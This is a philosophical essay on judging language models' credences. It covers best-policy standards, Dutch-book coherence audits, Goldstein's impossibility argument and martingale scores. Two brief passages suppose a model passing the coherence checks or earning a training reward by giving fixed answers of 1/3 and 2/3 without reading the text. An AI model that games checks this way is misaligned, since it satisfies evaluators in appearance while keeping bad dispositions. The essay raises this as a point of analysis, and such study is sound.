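The work on fallible plans suggests a third standard of rationality, the best-policy standard. Under this standard, an output is rational if and only if the most accurate policy available to a system with the same error rates would produce it in the same state. Lasonen-Aarnio's scores for feasible dispositions are based on a similar idea, but the best-policy standard can also specify an exact credence.

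The three standards can give three different answers. Suppose the hand is at 1, but a system with a 10% error rate responds as if it were at 2.

| Standard | Credence in 1 | Credence in 2 | Credence in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-matching | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Dispositional | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Best-policy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The evidence is {1, 2}, which supports the first row. The second row is based on the assumption that a system disposed to conditionalize on its evidence would misread the clock in the same way and take the evidence to be {1, 2, 3}. The third row is furthest from the truth in this case, but the policy that produces it does best over all the cases combined.

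Isaacs and Russell compare updating to designing a robot, where the question is how to assemble the available parts to "build the best believing machine". They don't discuss language models, so the application that follows is an inference from their theory and Gallow's, which neither they nor Gallow have tested.

An evaluator would first have to measure how often a model confuses one kind of evidence with another. Without feedback, for example, Ranjan and colleagues' models attributed 76.3% of the user's words to the user, but also 61.5% of their own. Suppose that such a model takes "the museum opens on Mondays" to be something the tourist said, and that the tourist and the model were equally likely to have said it. The chance that it really came from the tourist is

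0.763 / (0.763 + 0.615) ≈ 0.554

Now suppose that the tourist's word would justify raising a credence of 0.5 to 0.8, whereas the model's own earlier guess would justify no change. Gallow's rule then gives

0.554 × 0.8 + 0.446 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67

If the tourist had made the remark, a model's stated confidence of 80% would match its evidence. The model would still be overconfident by the best-policy standard, because it can't reliably tell such remarks from its own guesses.

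The model may lack information about its own error rates, but this does not necessarily excuse the overconfidence. Engineers who have measured the rates could correct for them through training or in the software around the model. If the standard uses rates that only the engineers know, faulting an output is partly a criticism of the design. Many more outputs will pass if the standard uses only the information about its errors that the model could have had.

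The best policy also depends on what else the model can do. If it can search the transcript for the tourist's remark, the most accurate policy is to search first, and 67% is no longer good enough. An evaluator must also choose which cases to use when measuring errors, which raises the generality problem again. Ranjan and colleagues tested pairs of words, but a model might confuse sources much less often in a conversation about museums.

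One attraction of the standard is that we don't have to decide in advance what counts as a model's evidence. Isaacs and Russell prove that, for errors of the kind in the clock and café cases, conditionalizing on a set of facts is the best plan if and only if the agent never confuses one of these facts with another and its response doesn't depend on differences that the facts leave open. A model might always recognize whether a search returned a page, but sometimes mistake an outdated page for a current one. Its measured errors would then determine which facts could serve as its evidence. We would still need a prior, so we would still have to decide how to treat the old guidebooks.

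Some models may also resemble the woman with the musical brother. If training left a model able to write only "yes", "no" or "not sure", it couldn't express a credence of 0.9, and its best policy would depend on how bad a confident mistake would be. It might reasonably answer "yes" to a question about a museum and "not sure" to one about a child's dose of medicine, even if the evidence for "yes" were equally strong in both cases.

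## Tests that do not require knowing the evidence

An evaluator often can't find out what evidence a model had in its context and weights, or how often the model misreads evidence of that kind, but can still detect some mistakes. For example, no evidence supports a contradiction, so if a model answers both that a museum opens on Mondays and that it doesn't, at least one of those answers is unsupported.

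We can test credences the same way. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 to the museum being open on Mondays and 0.5 to it being closed. Evidence that supports 0.6 for open supports 0.4 for closed, so no evidence supports both of the model's figures. They add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so at least one must be off by 0.05 or more, though we can't tell which.

The evaluator doesn't even have to decide whether evidence is transparent, because all the updating rules in the clock example give credences that sum to 1. But a pass is much less informative than a failure, because credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent even if the evidence supports 0.2 and 0.8.

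### A guaranteed loss

A bookmaker can turn this inconsistency into a Dutch book, as with Gemini's forecasts about Taiwan. Suppose the model buys two tickets at prices equal to its credences, one that pays 1 if the museum opens and one that pays 1 if it stays closed. The model pays 1.1 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.1 whether or not the museum opens. If its credences had summed to 0.9, a bookmaker could have made the same profit by buying the tickets from it. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bookmaker can construct such a set of bets if and only if the credences are incoherent.

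The size of the loss means little by itself, because doubling the stakes doubles it, as Filbry and colleagues point out. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore limit the bookmaker's total stake to 1 and calculate the largest profit that the bookmaker can guarantee:

profit = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (tᵢ − pᵢ)], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for claim i, and tᵢ is 1 if the claim is true in the outcome and 0 if it isn't. The stake bᵢ is negative if the bookmaker bets against the claim. In the museum case, the bookmaker sells half a ticket of each kind, takes 0.55 and pays out 0.5. The profit is 0.05, which is also the smallest error the model could have made.

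The two numbers agree because the profit always equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one probability. If evidence supports only coherent probabilities, the profit is a lower limit on how far the model's probabilities are from those its evidence supports. We can calculate this limit without knowing the evidence, and it applies even to a chatbot that never bets.

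Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock market cases. Each model read a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 claims about the next day's return, with a separate session for each claim. In one especially bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, in units of the stock's usual variation, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1, although the two parts add to 0.7833. A bookmaker who divided the stake equally among the three claims would make a guaranteed profit of about 0.011.

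The average profit ranged from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but Brier scores differed far less across models, from 0.197 to 0.216.

GPT-OSS became less coherent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". One of the largest increases in incoherence came when the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Every question came with the same remark, including questions about opposite claims, so a model that moved each answer toward 70% would favour both a claim and its negation. We don't have to decide whether the gut feeling counts as evidence, because the answers should be coherent either way.

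### Goldstein's argument that coherence is impossible

According to Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, incoherence follows from the way language models turn probabilities over words into answers.

1. An ideally rational model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they reflect how likely the claims expressed by the text are. For example, it gives "yes" the same probability after "Is A true?" as it gives "no" after "Is A not true?"
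2. The model is uncertain how likely things are, so it spreads its token probability over several different answers.
3. It gives the answer with the highest probability or draws one at random.
4. So it will state incoherent probabilities when someone asks it related questions separately.

To apply Goldstein's example to the museum, suppose a model assigns probabilities to three hypotheses about when the museum opens. These probabilities are the weights.

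| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of nine o'clock | Chance of ten o'clock | Chance of nine or ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that always gives the most likely answer will give 30% for nine o'clock and 40% for ten, but only 30% for "nine or ten", because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. If it trades tickets that pay $100 at these prices, it will buy the two separate tickets for $70 and sell the combined one for $30. The payouts cancel out, so it is certain to lose $40.

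Drawing answers at random doesn't help, since three independent draws would be consistent with each other only about 17% of the time. A person who was unsure between these hypotheses could instead take weighted averages, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%, and the first two add up to the third.

Goldstein extends the argument from predictions to choices. A model that spreads its probability over several rankings can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and will then pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with the option it started with.

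The second premise doesn't fit all current models. Goldstein's example requires every hypothesis to have a weight below one half. If no answer had a probability above one half, all five runs would agree at most about 6% of the time. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, GPT-OSS gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time. Its answers were still incoherent, so most of the incoherence must have another cause. Averaging the five answers also helped only a little, though it would have removed much of the error from random draws.

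Goldstein defends the premise by pointing out that training rewards a model for matching the variety of its training text, and that a model certain of one continuation would predict that text badly. This describes pre-training well, but later training can reward a correct answer instead, and a model trained that way might put nearly all its probability on "21%", "25%" and "46%". Goldstein accepts that such a model may be conceivable. The argument therefore shows a tension between predicting text and stating coherent probabilities, a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

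### An audit of the probability axioms

The first premise describes an ideal, and we can measure how far a real model is from it. In September 2026, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The test used 100 questions about whether one sentence follows from another and 60 about what passages from medical research support. Exactly one of three labels, such as "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", applied to each question.

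One audit used ten questions about which of three labels was right. For each label, it asked whether the label applied, whether it didn't apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth question asked which label was right. Probability theory determines how the ten answers must relate, so the audit could check them against each other without knowing the correct label.

The table covers 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether a label applied and the other asking whether it didn't. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. The researchers read Qwen's probabilities both from its first answer token and from the numbers it stated.

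| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "no" favoured in both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured in both | 31 | 4 | 47 |

Qwen's token probabilities were far from semantically coherent. For the label "entailment", they averaged 0.11 for the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 for the claim that it didn't. Qwen's stated numbers leaned the opposite way, although they came from the same weights, so some of the incoherence must come from how the evaluator reads the model's credence rather than from any single set of credences inside the model.

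Jev returns slightly different probabilities when someone repeats a question, but this would account for an average distance of only 0.013. The main cause was that Jev's probabilities were too high, summing to 1.14 on average across the three labels when they should sum to 1. This is also a calibration error, and finding it did not require knowing which labels were right.

A very confident model can look coherent simply because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for such gaps. Li, He and Li therefore also compared pairs in which Jev and Qwen's token probabilities gave a label similar support. In these pairs, Jev's average distance was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so confidence doesn't explain the difference.

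The audit covered only one ordinary language model, with reasoning switched off, and used one wording for each kind of question. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording in general, and other models may do much better. The researchers also point out that a model could pass every check by always answering 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for its negation, without reading the text.

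### Whether separate chats have one believer

A Dutch book shows that an agent is irrational only if that agent holds all the credences in it. If one tourist thinks there is a 60% chance that the museum will open and another thinks there is a 50% chance that it won't, a bookmaker can profit by betting with both, but neither tourist has made a logical mistake. Answers from separate chats might be like the credences of the two tourists, because neither chat contains the other's answer.

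Asking the questions together can greatly reduce incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS all 14 questions in one prompt, the remaining incoherence was roughly as much as rounding would produce. However, asking Jev all ten questions in one request left its average distance at 0.064.

Goldstein suggests that each conversation might have its own agent, which makes its later answers fit its earlier ones, while the underlying model has no coherent view. But coherence within a conversation is easy to achieve, because a model that has already given a claim a 60% probability can get 40% for its negation by subtraction, even if the 60% was a wild guess. Asking the two questions in separate chats better tests whether the model reaches compatible answers independently.

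We can apply the evidence-matching standard without assuming that the answers come from a single believer. The separate sessions had the same weights and list of returns, so they had the same prior and almost the same evidence. Only the question differed, and asking whether a return will be above zero instead of below it gives no information about the stock. If the answers are inconsistent, at least one of them doesn't match that evidence. We need a single believer only if we also want to call someone irrational for holding both credences.

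### Predictable changes of mind

The martingale property, which philosophers call reflection, constrains how a credence should change over time, which coherence at one time does not. It requires a person's current credence to equal the average credence they expect to have later. If someone with a credence of 0.5 expected it to average 0.7 after reading the museum's page, they would already have a reason to raise it.

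In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turn this property into a test. They fit a straight line to a model's changes in credence over many questions:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × prior credence + error

The score is the slope β₁. Suppose a model's credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 move to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. To get the slope, we multiply each prior's distance from the average prior by the corresponding distance for its change, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances of the priors:

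β₁ = ((−0.3)(−0.1) + (0)(0) + (0.3)(0.1)) / ((−0.3)² + 0² + 0.3²) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 1/3

A positive score means the model's high credences tend to rise and its low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative score means the reverse.

The study tested six models on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. Models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the answer after each step. Some prompts told the models to think critically, while others told them to argue only for what they already believed.

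The table shows scores for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Forecasts, no added instruction | Forecasts, told to be critical | Forecasts, told to argue for their own view | Opinions, no added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.121 |
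| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.104 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for research papers and 0.103 for opinions. None of the 18 forecasting scores from debates differed significantly from zero.

These slopes are for a single step, and the effects of small slopes can add up. If the slope stayed at 0.05 for ten steps, a credence that started 0.10 above the point where the model wouldn't change its mind would end about 0.16 above it.

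Telling a model to argue for its own view should have produced strong entrenchment. This instruction raised most of the forecasting scores, but the average across all three subjects was 0.082, compared with 0.075 without an added instruction. For research papers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 had significantly negative scores under this instruction. The score therefore didn't reliably detect entrenchment that the researchers had tried to cause.

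They also compared the scores with accuracy. In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, a score of 0 went with a Brier score just below 0.25, the value a model would get by always answering 50%. A score of 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25. The researchers didn't demonstrate a similar link for research papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The forecasting result suggests that a high score is a useful warning of inaccuracy, though it needn't indicate irrationality.

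### What a non-zero score shows

The martingale property concerns what an agent expects by its own credences, but the regression uses what actually happened, which can differ from what the agent expected even if it updates perfectly.

Suppose an agent gives credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to three equally large groups of claims, and then learns which claims are true. If 10%, 50% and 90% of them are true, its average credence in each group moves to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives a score of 1/3. The agent gets this score because its earlier credences were too cautious, even though it is coherent and has followed its evidence exactly. If 30%, 50% and 70% of the claims had been true, the same agent would have scored −1/3 because its earlier credences were too extreme.

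The score still shows that someone who knew the pattern could have improved the agent's earlier credences. Once the agent has learned about its own record, it should make that correction itself, and if it continues as before, it fails to use its evidence. The models in this experiment had no such record in their prompts.

Evidence that isn't transparent creates another exception. In the three-position clock example, a viewer who conditionalizes would score −2/3 on the claims that the hand is at position 2 and that it isn't. Defenders of conditionalization and supporters of Gallow's rule disagree about whether that is irrational, so the score can't settle the question.

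He and colleagues also tested reasoning that brought in no new outside evidence. Even without such evidence, calculation can justify a change in credence. A model might reasonably give a credence of 0.7 to the claim that 17 × 24 is more than 400 and then work out that the product is 408. If a model's first impressions are good but cautious, reasoning will raise its high credences and lower its low ones, and its score will be positive.

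*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property only to the sequence of answers that a model generates itself, which separates changes caused by the model's own output from those caused by outside evidence. A systematic shift in this sequence means that the model's view drifts as it produces more answers. But useful calculation could also cause a drift that violates this version of the property.

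The original experiment may also have measured GPT-4o's credences rather than those of the model that wrote the trace. GPT-4o had to give its own probabilities "as an independent third-party observer". If a trace contains only arguments for a conclusion the model had already reached, GPT-4o would become more confident as it read, while the model's credence stayed the same. Two people each rated about 20 problems, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, but this shows only that people and GPT-4o read the traces similarly.

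Measurement errors tend to lower the score. If a measured prior is too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, even if the real credence hasn't changed. Suppose a model's credences never change and have a variance of 0.04 across questions, and the measurement errors are independent with a variance of 0.01. The score will be −0.01 / 0.05, or −0.2. Such errors can't explain the positive scores, which would have been higher without them.

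Such errors matter more for experiments that find overreaction. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected the score for these errors and applied it to five frontier models that chose laboratory experiments and received the results. The corrected scores were still negative, and the models' beliefs changed most after the first results.

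New data therefore produced the opposite pattern to reasoning alone. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to the data, but credences that were too extreme before any results arrived would also give a negative score. The scores were negative even when the prompt hid all the chemistry. If a model strongly favoured some options while knowing nothing about them, the fault would be in its prior rather than in how it updated.

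### Why incoherence is a fault

A test can find incoherence, but philosophers disagree about what makes incoherence a fault. On one view, coherence is a requirement of rationality in itself. John Broome, for example, thinks that being rational is simply meeting requirements of this kind.

Lasonen-Aarnio's *Coherence as Competence* (2021) gives two cases that seem to support this view. Jay believes, against his evidence, that global warming is a hoax. Ray believes the same thing, but also believes that he shouldn't, given his evidence. Ray seems to have a further, more obvious fault. A requirement of coherence explains this easily, since both men ignore their evidence but only Ray's beliefs conflict with each other.

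Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this explanation fails in other cases. In one, Ace believes both a claim and its negation, but he can't tell, even by careful introspection, that he believes the negation. He breaks the requirement without seeming obviously irrational. In another, Al believes that a reliable newspaper reported something and that there is no reason to distrust the report, yet he doesn't believe what it reported. His beliefs violate none of the usual requirements, but he seems irrational in much the same way as Ray.

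Defenders of the requirement can reply that Ace breaks it but has an excuse. Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that people can have excuses for breaking any real rule. But philosophers introduced these requirements to explain our judgements about irrationality, and those judgements don't closely match the requirements.

Lasonen-Aarnio instead extends her account of akrasia to other kinds of incoherence, which she thinks usually reveal a bad disposition. A candidate for a lifeguard's job does nothing when a swimmer seems to be drowning, but the scene is a realistic simulation, so he has no real reason to jump in. We still shouldn't hire him, because no human could reliably respond to real emergencies while ignoring simulations that look the same. Ray's readiness to ignore his own conclusions about the evidence is a bad disposition in the same way.

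This account mainly concerns beliefs and intentions, not credences, but it extends naturally to the audit. Qwen's token probabilities often favoured "no" for both a label and its negation. This suggests that Qwen tends to reject certain kinds of statement whatever the text supports, which would also cause errors on unpaired questions. GPT-OSS's much smaller gaps are what we might expect from a fairly good estimator that takes each question separately. Someone who treats coherence as a requirement in itself would count both models' gaps as violations, though of very different sizes.

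A model answering in separate chats is a little like Ace, since it can't find its other answers by examining the current conversation. Innocent's case is different because her contradiction comes from the scrambler rather than her dispositions. Lasonen-Aarnio largely sets aside incoherence that someone causes by interfering with a brain, but Innocent would still violate a strict requirement of coherence.

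The disagreement matters for training. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that engineers could reward models for leaving a bookmaker no guaranteed profit. A model could earn that reward by learning to answer 1/3 and 2/3 to every question in the audit. This would correct one fault if coherence is a requirement in itself, even if the model acquired others. But if incoherence matters only as a sign of bad dispositions, training would remove the sign and make the dispositions worse.
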